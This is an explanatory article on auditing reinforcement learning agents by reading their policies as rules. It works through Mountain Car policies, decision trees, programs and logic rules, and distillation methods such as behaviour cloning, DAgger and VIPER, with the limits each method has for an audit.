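# Auditing learned agents by reading their policies as rules

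## Policies, readable rules and the questions an audit asks

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to act by trying actions and receiving numerical scores for the results. Researchers use it to train agents that play video games, steer simulated cars and control robots. Training produces a policy, the function that maps what the agent observes to the action it takes. The policy is usually a neural network, a large set of numbers that nobody can read as a description of behaviour. Some researchers therefore try to express the behaviour in a form people can read, such as a decision tree, a short program or a logical formula. One reason to want a readable policy is to audit the agent, which means checking before deployment what it will do and whether that is acceptable.

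### A car in a valley

A small control task is enough to introduce the vocabulary. In the Farama Foundation's *Mountain Car*, the documentation for a common version of an exercise that dates from 1990, a car starts near the bottom of a valley and has to reach a flag on the right-hand hill. The state, which is what the agent observes, consists of two numbers, the car's position (from −1.2 to 0.6) and its velocity (from −0.07 to 0.07). There are three actions: accelerate left, do nothing, accelerate right, numbered 0, 1 and 2. Two equations then give the next state:

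```
new velocity = velocity + 0.001 × (action − 1) − 0.0025 × cos(3 × position)
new position = position + new velocity
```

The engine changes the velocity by 0.001 per step and gravity by up to 0.0025, so the engine is too weak to drive the car straight up the steeper slopes, and the car has to rock back and forth to gather speed. The reward is −1 for every step, so the total is higher when the car arrives sooner. An episode is one run of the task, which starts with the car at rest and ends when it reaches position 0.5 or has taken 200 steps. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward, usually with later rewards counting somewhat less than earlier ones.

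Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, print a policy for this task in two ways. In the first version the program loads a file and calls a function named "predict", which tells a reader nothing. The second version writes out the arithmetic. It computes one score per action, and the agent takes the action with the highest score:

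```
left    =  0.969 × position − 30.830 × velocity + 0.575
nothing = −0.205 × position + 22.592 × velocity − 0.630
right   = −0.763 × position +  8.237 × velocity + 0.054
```

For a car at rest at position −0.5, the scores are about 0.09, −0.53 and 0.44, so it accelerates right. If the same car is rolling left at 0.01, the scores become 0.40, −0.75 and 0.35, and it accelerates left. A reader can see from just nine numbers that the policy adds to the car's existing swing.

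A neural network with two hidden layers of 64 units would hold 4,547 numbers for the same task. In the common design, each unit adds up the weighted outputs of the previous layer and passes the sum on only if it is positive, so the effect of any one weight depends on which other units are active in that state. A patient reader could still calculate an action, but no part of the network would correspond to "push left when rolling left". The network lacks decomposability, which Lipton (2016) defines in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* as every input, parameter and calculation having an intuitive explanation.

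### Four questions

The simplest question an auditor can ask is what the agent will do in a given state. In the written-out policy, when the car is at position 0.3 and climbing towards the flag at a speed of 0.05, the three actions score −0.68, 0.44 and 0.24. Coasting has the highest score, so the car coasts. Each step loses a point, so this would be a fault if accelerating got the car to the flag sooner. Working through the task's equations shows that the car takes five steps either way. An auditor can therefore find the action from the rules alone, but needs the equations as well to judge whether it matters.

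An auditor will also want to know whether the agent can ever reach a harmful outcome, which may come many steps after the action that caused it. In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) checked a decision tree that plays a simplified version of the video game Pong, in which a paddle has to keep a ball from falling off the bottom of the screen. They tested whether any permitted starting position and velocity led to a missed ball, and their checking program found a case that did. Kohler and colleagues describe a narrower query for a simulated moon lander, which checks whether the policy would push the craft downwards in any state close to the ground. A "yes" warns only of a possible crash, because the query concerns a single action and not what follows from it.

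Another question in an audit is whether the agent acts on the features it should. *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Verma, Murali and colleagues, 2018) includes a program that controls acceleration in a car-racing simulator. The program receives readings from 29 sensors but uses only two, the car's position relative to the middle of the track and the engine speed. When the car is within 0.001 of the middle, the program aims for an engine speed of 0.44 (in the simulator's units), and otherwise for 0.40. Someone who knows racing can judge whether the other 27 readings should count, which is hard to do with a network that takes in all of them.

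A model may also use a sensible feature wrongly. Lipton retells a case from outside reinforcement learning in which a model rated pneumonia patients as less likely to die if they also had asthma. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals treated those patients more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first would have taken that treatment away from them.

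The last question in an audit is whether anyone can correct a fault once they have found it. In the racing program, an engineer could lower 0.40 to 0.35 and know that the change directly affects every situation in which the car is off the middle line, and no others. It could also have later effects, because the car would arrive in different states. A network has no such number to change, so the usual remedy is more training, which may alter behaviour elsewhere. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists the ability to edit a policy as an advantage of programs, along with interpretability and verifiability. A repair need not change the rules, however. In the Pong case, Bastani and colleagues showed that changing the game by making the paddle slightly longer removed the failure.

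### Verification and validation

Engineers check a system in two ways. Verification establishes whether the system meets its specification, a precise statement of what behaviour is allowed or required. Validation establishes whether the system, or the specification itself, does what its users want. *STL* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024) takes this distinction from a software engineering standard of the IEEE, a professional body for engineers, and notes that other fields define the distinction differently or dispute that it exists.

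Mountain Car shows why the distinction between verification and validation matters. Suppose the specification is that the car must never hit the left-hand wall. A policy that never uses the accelerator passes verification, because the car rocks gently at the bottom of the valley for 200 steps, but the agent is useless. The proof would not reveal this, because the mistake is in the specification. Hurley and colleagues cite the safety engineer Nancy Leveson's observation that nearly all accidents involving software come from unsafe requirements rather than errors in implementing them. Validation needs a person who can compare the stated behaviour with the intended one, and Hurley and colleagues found that people do this poorly when the statement is a logical formula.

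Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) argue in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* that nobody can write a complete specification for a complex task. For example, nobody can list every scenario in which a semi-autonomous car might fail. A machine can check precise concerns, such as which sensor readings would take the car 10 centimetres off the road, but not vaguer ones such as "safe urban driving". Doshi-Velez and Kim think explanations are useful for these vaguer concerns because they can reveal gaps in the problem statement. They see no need for an explanation where errors have no serious consequences, or where long study and use in the field have given good grounds for trust, as with aircraft collision avoidance. An audit therefore does not always need readable rules, and the case for them is strongest where the agent is new and the specification incomplete.

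The law is moving towards checks before use, but not towards readable rules specifically. The consolidated text of the EU's AI Act on the European Commission's *Article 9* page requires providers to test high-risk systems before placing them on the market or putting them into service, using metrics and probabilistic thresholds defined in advance. This duty does not apply yet. AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* gives 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 as the starting dates for the two groups of high-risk systems.

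### The claims behind a readable policy

The proposal to audit an agent by reading its rules rests on several claims, and each can fail while the ones before it hold.

1. Someone can obtain rules for the task.
2. The rules perform well, in the sense of earning a high reward.
3. The rules describe what will run. If the deployed agent is still the network from which somebody copied the rules, they are evidence about it only so far as the two choose the same actions.
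4. People who read the rules understand them.
5. That understanding exposes faults.

Researchers can settle the first two in a simulator, and the third is partly a decision about what to deploy. The claims about people need experiments with people, which are rare. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) searched a large database and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI, but could identify only 128 (0.7%) that tested their explanations on people. They searched by keywords in titles and abstracts, so they will have missed some studies, but they point out that even a tenfold undercount would leave the share at 7%. They also cite a survey of explainable reinforcement learning by Wells and Bednarz, in which 17 of 25 papers had no user testing.

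Suh and colleagues found that some of the untested papers claimed to need no experiment because the method was explainable by design. It is easy to argue the same about a policy in the form of a tree or a program. Even an experiment that supports the fourth claim may not settle the fifth, because a reader can correctly work out that the car coasts at position 0.3 without knowing whether it should.

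### What counts as understanding a policy

Lipton defines simulatability strictly enough to test. A model is simulatable if a person can take in the whole of it at once, which he explains as being able to go through every calculation behind an output in reasonable time. He notes that for some models this involves two conditions, one on the computation needed for a single output and one on the total size of the model. Kohler and colleagues apply both to policies, asking how hard it is to work out the action in one state and how hard it is to read the entire policy.

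For the nine-number Mountain Car policy, explaining one action takes about the same amount of reading as checking the whole policy, because every number enters into every action. In a decision tree, the difference grows quickly with depth. A full tree ten levels deep contains 1,023 yes-or-no tests but uses only 10 of them to choose any one action. An auditor can follow a single path to explain the action in one state, but has to consider the other paths as well to rule out a harmful action everywhere. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) raises this problem with the trees that Bastani and colleagues' method produces, arguing that one can always extract the rules that led to an action, but that a person cannot do the computation unaided when the tree is deep.

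Lipton concludes that no class of model is interpretable in itself. A deep tree or an unwieldy list of rules may be less transparent than a compact neural network. He grants that "reasonable time" is subjective, but thinks that human limits keep the disagreement within a few orders of magnitude. He set reinforcement learning aside, so he did not consider that policies are harder to follow because the agent acts repeatedly. To follow the car through a full episode by hand, a reader would compute three scores up to 200 times and update the position and velocity after each step.

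An auditor could find out whether readers understand a given policy through application-grounded evaluation, one of three kinds of evaluation that Doshi-Velez and Kim distinguish. It puts real users on the real task, or on part of it. For an audit, this would mean giving the rules to the people who have to approve the agent and counting the faults they find. Doshi-Velez and Kim add that the results need to be compared with how well the same people do with explanations written by other humans. Such studies are slow and expensive, but they test what matters in an audit, which is whether the people approving the agent can find its faults by reading the rules.

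Human-grounded evaluation still uses human participants but simplifies the task so that laypeople can take part. The experimenter might show someone the rules and a state and ask which action the agent will take (forward simulation), or ask what would have to change for the agent to act differently (counterfactual simulation). In a weaker design, participants see two explanations and choose the better one. This collects opinions about clarity, but an auditor would also want to see participants' predictions of what the agent will do.

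The last kind, functionally-grounded evaluation, involves no people. Researchers compare policies on a proxy metric that stands in for human understanding, such as the number of nodes in a tree. This is practical even for thousands of policies. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider it most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the class of model or the metric. A smaller tree is evidence of a more understandable policy only if someone has shown that smaller trees help the intended readers do their task.

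## Choosing the form of the rules and the features they mention

Anyone who writes a policy as rules must choose the form of the rules and the features they can mention. Both choices limit what an auditor can later learn, however good the training is. Six forms recur in the research, and Mountain Car is simple enough that a version of each fits on one line.

| Form | A version for Mountain Car |
|---|---|
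| Linear formula | work out one weighted sum per action and take the action with the highest |
| Decision tree | if velocity ≤ 0, push left; otherwise push right |
| Oblique tree | if 1.732 × position − 39.067 × velocity + 0.521 > 0, push left; otherwise push right |
| Program | until position ≥ 0.5, repeat: push in the direction of travel |
| First-order logic rules | push_left(car) if moving_left(car); push_right(car) if not moving_left(car) |
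| Temporal-logic formula | eventually, within 200 steps, position ≥ 0.5 |

### Reading a linear formula

The nine-number policy that Kohler and colleagues print is a linear formula. As calculated earlier, a car at rest at position −0.5 pushes right. If the same car is rolling left at 0.02, the three scores are:

```
left    = −0.485 + 0.617 + 0.575 =  0.71
nothing =  0.103 − 0.452 − 0.630 = −0.98
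right   =  0.382 − 0.165 + 0.054 =  0.27
```

The "left" formula minus the "right" formula is 1.732 × position − 39.067 × velocity + 0.521, so "left" has the higher value whenever this difference is positive. At position −0.5, the policy switches between the two at a velocity of about −0.009. When the car is at rest, it pushes right from any position below −0.30 and left from any position above it. The policy coasts only when the car is moving right quickly. At position −0.5, that takes a velocity of 0.067, close to the maximum of 0.07.

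A reader can get all of this with school algebra by comparing the formulas, since only the differences between their scores affect the action. Adding the same amount to all three scores would change no action. The velocity weight in the "right" formula is positive (8.237), but the velocity weight for "nothing" is larger (22.592), so a car that is moving right fast enough stops pushing.

The size of a weight can also mislead, because it depends on the units. In the "left" formula, velocity has a weight about 32 times that of position. But velocity varies by only 0.14 across its range and position by 1.8, so velocity can change the score by 4.3 and position by 1.7. The formula alone does not show whether the car ever reaches the flag.

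With two features, the policy can be drawn on paper as a few straight lines. A linear policy for Pong with 20 features and six actions would have 126 numbers and couldn't be drawn this way.

### Straight and slanted tests

*Synthesizing Programmatic Policies with Actor-Critic Algorithms and ReLU Networks* (Orfanos and Lelis, 2023) includes a tree for a version of Mountain Car in which the agent chooses any acceleration between −1 and 1. The trained policy has one test and a formula on each side of it. Orfanos and Lelis noticed that the velocity term outweighed the others and reduced the policy to the rule in the table, which pushes left when the car is moving left and otherwise pushes right. The short rule received an average reward of 92.2, compared with 92.8 for the original policy. A reward of 90 counts as solving the task.

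This tree is about as readable as a policy can get. It differs slightly from the trained policy, so an auditor needs to know which of the two will run. It is also easy to see that the tree and the linear formula disagree at the start of the episode, at rest in the valley, where the tree pushes left and the formula pushes right.

An ordinary decision tree tests one feature at a time, so its boundaries run parallel to the axes. The linear policy's boundary is slanted, so an ordinary tree could only approximate it with a staircase of many tests, while an oblique tree needs one. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* presents *INTERPRETER*, which restricts each test to either one feature or the difference between two, such as the player's current horizontal position minus the previous one. On the Atari video games in that paper, no single-feature tree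 came close to the networks it imitated, even with many nodes.

The paper argues that such differences stay easy to understand because they represent things like distances. This holds when the two features share a unit, but it is less convincing for another program in the same paper, which imitates a human schedule for fertilising maize in a crop simulator. The schedule is simple, with amounts of 27, 35 and 54 applied at 39, 45 and 80 days after sowing. The program reproduces it perfectly, and an agricultural expert confirmed that the features it relies on make sense. But its tests check whether nitrogen minus days since planting is below −39.5, or whether nitrogen minus biomass is below −930.64. Nobody uses nitrogen minus days as a quantity, and a reader who did not already know the schedule would struggle to work it out from these tests.

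A general oblique test is harder still, since it can give every feature its own weight. Orfanos and Lelis suggest penalising large weights during training so that many fall to zero. This works well only when the underlying network has a single hidden layer.

### Oblique trees and neural networks

The underlying network matters because Orfanos and Lelis obtain their trees by translating neural networks exactly. They start from ReLU networks, a common design in which a hidden unit passes on its sum only if that sum is positive. In any state, some units are on and the others are off. As long as that pattern stays the same, the output is a weighted sum of the inputs. The translation therefore turns each hidden unit into a test of whether its sum is positive, and ends each path through the tree with the weighted sum for that path's pattern.

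Their worked example has two inputs and three hidden units:

```
unit 1 = −2.7 × x1 − 0.8 × x2 − 0.4
unit 2 =  0.2 × x1 + 2.0 × x2 + 0.6
unit 3 =  1.0 × x1 − 0.1 × x2 + 1.2
output = −2.0 × unit 1 − 2.4 × unit 2 + 1.2 × unit 3 + 1.4
         (a negative unit counts as 0)
```

For the inputs 0.5 and −0.5, the units come to −1.35, −0.30 and 1.75. Only the third is on, so the output is 1.2 × 1.75 + 1.4 = 3.5. In the tree, the same inputs fail the first two tests and pass the third. This path ends in the formula 1.2 × x1 − 0.12 × x2 + 2.84, which also gives 3.5. Orfanos and Lelis prove that the tree and the network agree on every input.

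Lee and Jaakkola (2019), in *Oblique Decision Trees from Derivatives of ReLU Networks*, prove a related result for a different kind of network, called "locally constant", which uses the on-off pattern of a ReLU network to look up a fixed output. They show that these networks can represent exactly the same functions as oblique trees with a fixed output at each leaf. The network can also be more compact than the tree, since M units can represent a tree with 2^M leaves.

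The translated rules become hard to read because the number of paths can double with each added unit. Three units give up to eight paths, and 32 give up to about 4.3 billion. An exact translation preserves everything the network does, so it cannot make the behaviour simpler. The rules can only become more readable if they use fewer tests or fewer features in each test.

Orfanos and Lelis tried two ways of getting a smaller tree, one of which was to train a small network from the start. With trees of depth six, a simulated hopping robot scored 3,715, almost as much as the 3,749 it scored with 32 units. But a simulated running robot scored about a third less with the small trees than with the large ones (7,741 against 11,428).

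The other way is to prune the paths that the agent never took. In 100 episodes, the 32-unit networks used only about 200 to 5,000 on-off patterns, depending on the task. Pruning is risky for an audit because a path that never came up in those episodes may handle a rare emergency, and in that state the pruned tree would no longer match the network.

Orfanos and Lelis acknowledge that they assumed, without testing, that oblique trees are interpretable. In *Revisiting the Assessment of Programmatic Policy Interpretability*, Bashir, Bowling and Lelis point out that a neural network is itself a program, written in a language whose statements add layers and nodes. An auditor who knows only that a policy is a program therefore knows little about whether anyone can read it.

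### Programs in a small language

A domain-specific language (DSL) is a small programming language that limits which programs anyone can write for a task. The smallest grammar that Bashir and colleagues give allows only "if B then C", with two possible conditions and two possible commands, so it permits exactly four programs. A useful language is larger but still uses words from the task. One of their policies for MicroRTS, a strategy game in which each player's units gather resources, build and fight, begins:

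```
for unit u
    u.train(Worker, Right, 5)
    if u.canHarvest()
        u.harvest(2)
```

Someone who plays such games can guess most of this, but the order of the lines is easier to get wrong. An earlier paper, *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models* (Bashir, Bowling and Lelis, 2023), explains that once a program has given a unit an action, later lines cannot replace it, so earlier instructions have priority. In many programming languages a later assignment overwrites an earlier one, so a programmer who didn't know this rule could get the priorities backwards.

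Languages also differ in how often the program runs. A MicroRTS policy runs from the top at every time step. In Karel the Robot, a grid world designed for teaching programming, the program runs once and controls the whole episode. The same state can then lead to different actions depending on how far the program has got, so an auditor cannot predict the next action from the state alone.

In return, a DSL can express things that trees cannot. Orfanos and Lelis note that their translated networks never contain loops, and that some tasks need one, for example to keep moving right until the agent faces a wall. A DSL can also include parts that its readers already know, such as PID controllers, which engineers have long used. These respond to the current error, the accumulated error and the error's rate of change. A racing engineer may find a policy built from PID controllers easier to judge than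 an unfamiliar tree.

A program built from familiar parts can still be long. Orfanos and Lelis print a PID policy that balances a pendulum. It has only one if-then-else test but contains 28 numbers, and on one side of the test its response to accumulated error varies with the state.

### Logic rules and temporal formulas

First-order logic describes objects and the relations between them, so one rule can cover any number of objects of the same type. Delfosse, Dhami and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable and Explainable Logical Policies via Neurally Guided Symbolic Abstraction*, use it in a system called NUDGE. In a game where the agent has to fetch a key and reach a door, one rule is:

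```
right(agent) :- type(O1, agent), type(O2, key),
                not has_key(O1), on_right(O2, O1)
```

The symbol ":-" means "if", so the agent goes right if it does not have the key and the key is to its right. Rules like this are easy to adapt. In another game, the agent controls a fish that must avoid bigger fish. When the researchers changed the game so that colour instead of size determined which fish were dangerous, they replaced the condition "is bigger" with "same colour", without retraining. The edited rules scored 3.26, while a neural network trained on the original game scored −0.37. The comparison favours the rules, because a person edited them to reflect the change and could not edit the network in the same way.

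Someone who reads only the printed rules of a NUDGE policy misses part of how it works. Each rule has a learned weight, and each condition holds to a degree between 0 and 1. For "close by", that degree is a function of the distance between two objects. If one rule supports going right for the key and another supports jumping over an enemy, the weights help determine which action is more likely. When Delfosse and colleagues set every weight to 1, the average return in a game about opening chests fell from 5.66 to 0.51, about the same as random play (0.57).

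Temporal logic adds words such as "always" and "eventually" to describe how a system behaves over time. It usually specifies what an agent should achieve but not how. *Formal Policy Synthesis for Continuous-Space Systems via Reinforcement Learning* (2020) uses such formulas as specifications and trains an agent to satisfy them, but the resulting policy is still a neural network. The formula in the table rules out the car that idles in the valley for 200 steps, but many different policies satisfy it. A temporal formula could serve as a policy if it fixed the action in every state, as in "always, if velocity ≤ 0, push left, and otherwise push right", which is the decision tree with "always" added.

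### From pixels to named features

Mountain Car's two features already mean something to a reader. An agent that plays Atari games, however, usually receives the last four screens, each reduced to 84 by 84 grey pixels, for a total of 28,224 numbers. A tree could test whether pixel 3,412 is brighter than 0.5, but no reader would learn anything from that test. Something has to turn the pixels into objects before the rules can make sense.

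*OCAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2023) provides a tool that identifies the objects in more than 40 Atari games and gives each one's category, position, size and colour. It can find objects by searching the screen for known colours in expected places, or by reading their positions from the simulated console's 128 bytes of memory, which is about 50 times faster.

Even in this form the state can be large. Kohler and colleagues count 20 features for Pong, 180 for Seaquest, 188 for Space Invaders and 452 for Breakout. Some of their fairly simple policies solved Pong, but none that they tried solved Seaquest. Testing pairs of features makes the problem worse, because 20 features form 190 pairs and 452 form 101,926. INTERPRETER ran out of memory on the larger games until its developers removed features that never change, such as the positions of ladders. In Seaquest this cut the number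 of features from 172 to 54. Removing them is reasonable as long as features that were constant during training remain constant after deployment.

People can also choose the features themselves. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) build agents called SCoBots around concept bottlenecks, stages where a model computes named quantities and must base its decisions on them alone. A SCoBot first lists the objects, then computes relations between them with human-chosen functions, such as distance and speed, and finally picks an action with a decision tree. An expert can remove features the task does not need, such as colour in Pong, though colour matters in Ms. Pac-Man because it distinguishes dangerous ghosts from vulnerable ones.

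The choice of features therefore affects which form of rules is sufficient. If the features include "ball height minus paddle height", an ordinary tree can test that difference directly, so an oblique tree is unnecessary. This moves the complexity from the tree into the feature's definition, which an auditor has to read as part of the policy.

### Errors that the rules cannot show

NUDGE learned a rule that the agent should jump when an enemy is close. If the object detector misses the enemy, the agent does not jump, and it dies. Anyone who checks the rule will find nothing wrong with it, because the mistake happened before the rule was applied.

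Such mistakes are common when software has to find the objects from the screen. The OCAtari paper by Delfosse and colleagues compares detection methods by F1 score, which reaches 100 only when a method finds every object and reports no false ones. Over seven games, two methods that learn to discover objects, SPACE and SPOC, averaged 31.5 and 77.3, while reading the console's memory averaged 93.9. In Tennis the scores were 3.6, 40.2 and 99.3. These scores measure error only approximately, because the memory method was compared with a colour-based method that misses objects while they blink or are covered by another object. A detection also counted as correct if it fell within five pixels of the object's centre, and an error that small could change the action given by a rule that compares two heights.

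Most of the evidence for readable Atari policies shows what rules can do when the features are nearly right. NUDGE, SCoBots, INTERPRETER and the policies of Kohler and colleagues all take their Atari objects from OCAtari, and the SCoBots experiments explicitly assume that a trained object detector is available. A robot with a camera has no console memory to read objects from, so its auditor would need separate evidence about its detector. Recording the detected objects next to each action would also help because, as the OCAtari paper points out, an explicit list of objects lets people check whether bad behaviour came from a missed object, a misidentified one or faulty reasoning.

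A feature can also be missing. OCAtari defines objects as fairly small things that the agent can interact with, so it leaves out the maze walls in Ms. Pac-Man, which a player needs to navigate. If the features for Seaquest do not include the submarine's oxygen level, no rule can make the submarine surface in response to low oxygen. An auditor who reads only the rules has no sign that a feature is missing, so it makes sense to list what a competent operator would need to know and compare that list with the features.

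Newer research tries to reduce the work of defining features by hand. According to *CDE* (2025), an earlier method called LICORICE uses a vision-language model, which takes in both images and text, to label the concepts in a scene. People still have to choose the concepts beforehand, and these may differ from task to task. *CDE* instead uses segmentation masks, which mark the pixels that belong to each object and do not require a task-specific list. It also treats the vision-language model's output as a fallible training signal, and the policy does not rely on it directly. This should protect the agent from labelling errors, but it is less helpful to an auditor. A mask shows where an object is but does not state a relation such as "the key is on the right", and a concept used only in training does not give the finished policy a named input that rules could mention.

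## Copying a trained network into rules

After choosing a form of rules and a list of features, researchers often get the rules themselves by distillation, which trains a simpler policy to imitate an expert network that already performs the task. The network can label any state with an action, so training examples are easy to produce. Distillation replaces the problem of finding a policy from rewards alone with the easier one of fitting rules to a table of states and actions, and good algorithms for fitting decision trees to tables have existed for decades.

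### Behaviour cloning

The simplest form of distillation is behaviour cloning:

1. Run the agent with the expert network for many episodes.
2. Record each state and the action the network chooses there.
3. Fit a tree to the recorded pairs.

Most researchers use an algorithm called CART for the last step. It tries every feature and threshold, keeps the test that best separates the actions, and repeats this within each branch until it reaches a size limit.

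*Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) fits a tree for each agent in a team to 100,000 pairs from 1,000 episodes, with 50 features per state. The trees have about 1,800 tests each when limited to 15 levels, and about 4,200 when limited to 20. The paper then measures fidelity on another 20,000 pairs.

High fidelity on recorded states can be misleading, because the agent will not stay among those states once the tree controls it. Suppose a tree that copies a Mountain Car expert pushes the wrong way once. The car may now be slower than it ever was at that position in the recordings. The tree has no examples of this, so its next action may also be wrong and take the car further from the recorded states.

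Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give a limit on the damage. Let T be the number of steps in an episode, let ε be the share of the expert's states in which the copy chooses a different action, and let each step cost between 0 and 1. Then:

```
cost of the copy ≤ cost of the expert + T² × ε
```

T appears twice because the first mistake can happen at any of T steps and can spoil up to T steps after it. For example, two copies may both have a fidelity of 99.9% on the expert's states, which is an error rate of 1 in 1,000. In a 200-step episode, a copy that recovers immediately from every mistake makes 0.2 mistakes on average, while one that never recovers from its first mistake makes about 19. In a 400-step episode, the averages are 0.4 and about 71.

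Some tasks show this quadratic growth, but in others mistakes do less damage. Ross and colleagues also tested a program that reads handwritten words letter by letter and uses its guess for one letter to help with the next. A wrong guess affects only a small part of the next input, and cloning got 83.6% of the letters right, compared with 85.5% for their method.

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) gives a more favourable analysis for experts that always choose the same action in the same state. It considers copies trained with log loss, which penalises giving the expert's action a low probability. Its bound on the difference between the copy's episodes and the expert's does not contain the episode length and shrinks towards zero as demonstrations accumulate. The difference can shrink to zero only if some policy in the permitted class behaves just like the expert. A small tree can rarely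 match a large network exactly, so the result is not much help for short rules.

### DAgger

The method that Ross and colleagues propose is DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". It adds examples from the states that the copy itself reaches:

1. Fit a first tree by behaviour cloning.
2. Run the agent with the tree and record the states it reaches, including those its mistakes lead to.
3. Label each of these states with the action the expert would have taken.
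4. Add them to all the earlier examples and fit a new tree to the whole collection.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for a set number of rounds, then keep the tree that does best in validation.

The expert can also take some of the actions in step 2, with its share falling each round. This stops a poor early policy from filling the dataset with states that a better policy would never visit.

Two video games show why the extra states matter. In a kart race on a track floating in space, Ross and colleagues copied a human driver's steering into a linear policy. Cloning did not improve with more laps of data, because the laps were all similar and did not show how to recover from a mistake. After 15 rounds of DAgger, with one lap per round, the kart no longer fell off the track. In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped over obstacles from a distance. The cloned policy often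 got stuck against an obstacle, a position the expert had never been in. DAgger's later rounds included those positions, and the agent learned to get out of them.

DAgger's guarantee is:

```
cost of the best copy ≤ cost of the expert + u × T × ε + a constant
```

Here ε is the error of the best policy that the chosen form allows, averaged over the states from all rounds. The new term, u, is the most reward that a single wrong action can lose if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can usually recover within a few steps, u is small and the bound on lost reward grows only in proportion to T. But in cart-pole, a standard task in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, one badly timed push can drop the pole and lose the reward for every remaining step. There u grows with T, and the bound is quadratic again.

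The guarantee is also weaker for trees than it looks. If no small tree can imitate the expert in all the collected states, ε stays large no matter how many rounds the researcher runs. The proof requires a strongly convex measure of error, meaning one shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point. This holds for the linear policies in the two games but not for decision trees.

### VIPER and the cost of a mistake

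A short tree cannot copy everything, so it matters which mistakes it makes. Basic DAgger counts them all equally. Bastani and colleagues give a made-up example in which choosing by fidelity to the expert would favour a policy that gets no reward over one that does nearly as well as the expert. An agent starts in the middle of a corridor, and the expert walks left and takes a side exit just before the end for a reward of 30. The left end gives no reward, and the right end gives slightly less than 30. A policy that always goes left misses the exit but disagrees with the expert in only that one state, while a policy that always goes right disagrees almost everywhere.

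Their algorithm, VIPER, adds information about what each mistake would cost. It uses two quantities. Q\*(s,a) is the total reward to expect if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows the expert. V\*(s) is the total if it follows the expert from the start. The weight of a state is the difference between the expert's action and the worst one:

```
w(s) = V*(s) − min over a of Q*(s, a)
```

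If a state has two actions with values 10 and 9.9, its weight is 0.1, because either action is fine. If the values are 10 and −50, the weight is 60. VIPER follows the DAgger steps, but before fitting each tree it resamples the collected examples, selecting each state with probability proportional to its weight.

Suppose 990 of 1,000 collected states are harmless and 10 are critical. The weights total 99 for the harmless states and 600 for the critical ones, so the critical states make up 1% of the examples but about 86% of the total weight. If the tree has too few tests to get both groups right, CART will now use them on the critical states. A tree that matches the expert only in the critical states would have a fidelity of 1% and lose 99 points of reward across the collected states, while one that matches it only in the harmless states would have a fidelity of 99% and lose 600 points.

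This addition reflects a proof by Bastani and colleagues that the reward a copy loses is the sum of these differences in value over the states that the copy itself visits. With more than two actions, the weight is cruder because it measures only the gap between the best and worst actions. If the values are 10, 9.9 and −50, the weight is 60 even when the tree would only ever confuse the first two.

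For policies with a convex measure of error, the weighting removes u from the bound, as long as ε is the weighted error. If the copy is accurate in critical states, its performance loss then grows only in proportion to T. The theorem again doesn't cover decision trees, so VIPER is a heuristic.

On Atari Pong it worked well. Bastani and colleagues ran 80 rounds of 10 games each and compared how large a tree had to be to reach a given score:

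| Score in Pong (maximum 21) | VIPER | DAgger |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 nodes | 127 nodes |
| 20 | 127 nodes | 3,459 nodes |
| 21 | 769 nodes | 7,967 nodes |

VIPER's advantage over DAgger may not carry over to trees small enough to read. In *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*, Marton, Grams and colleagues (2024) compared VIPER with an unweighted, DAgger-style method, using trees with five levels of tests. On cart-pole, VIPER scored 457 out of 500 and the unweighted method scored 446. On a simulated moon lander, VIPER scored −200 and the unweighted method scored −197. In Pong, VIPER's advantage was smallest for the smallest trees. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) states that VIPER's trees are smaller than DAgger's but do not achieve the best possible balance between size and performance.

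### Choices that affect the result

VIPER's weights require action values, which not every expert supplies. The Pong expert was a deep Q-network, which estimates Q\* directly. Many other experts come from PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a training method that adjusts the probability of each action and does not estimate Q\*. For these experts, Bastani and colleagues use the logarithm of an action's probability as its value. If an expert gives two actions probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, the weight is about 4.6. For 0.6 and 0.4, it is about 0.4. The weight then measures the expert's confidence rather than how much reward a mistake would lose. An expert can give the same probability to an action that gains 0.1 as to one that avoids losing 60. Kohler and colleagues do not use this substitute and treat PPO experts as incompatible with the weighting. Continuous actions, such as any acceleration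 between −1 and 1, are also an obstacle because there is no short list of actions from which to pick the worst.

The expert and the rules can take different inputs, because the expert only has to supply an action for the same moment in the game. The Pong expert took the screen as input, while the tree took positions and velocities.

Two experts with the same score can also differ in how easy they are to copy. Marton and colleagues trained cart-pole networks with PPO and A2C, and both kinds scored a perfect 500. Eight-level trees copied from the PPO networks averaged 476, but those copied from the A2C networks averaged 223. The researchers suspect that the A2C policies were less settled, though they did not test this. If a copy is poor, it may be worth trying another expert before allowing a larger tree.

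A larger tree can earn more reward, but it takes longer to read. In Pong, VIPER's tree had to grow from 127 nodes to 769 to gain the last point, and an auditor might well decide that the point isn't worth the extra reading. For a simulated running robot, Bastani and colleagues needed 9,757 nodes to score 4,014, compared with the network's 4,189. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) proposes distilling a large tree, then removing parts step by step and measuring the reward after each step, so that an auditor can see how each simplification affects the reward.

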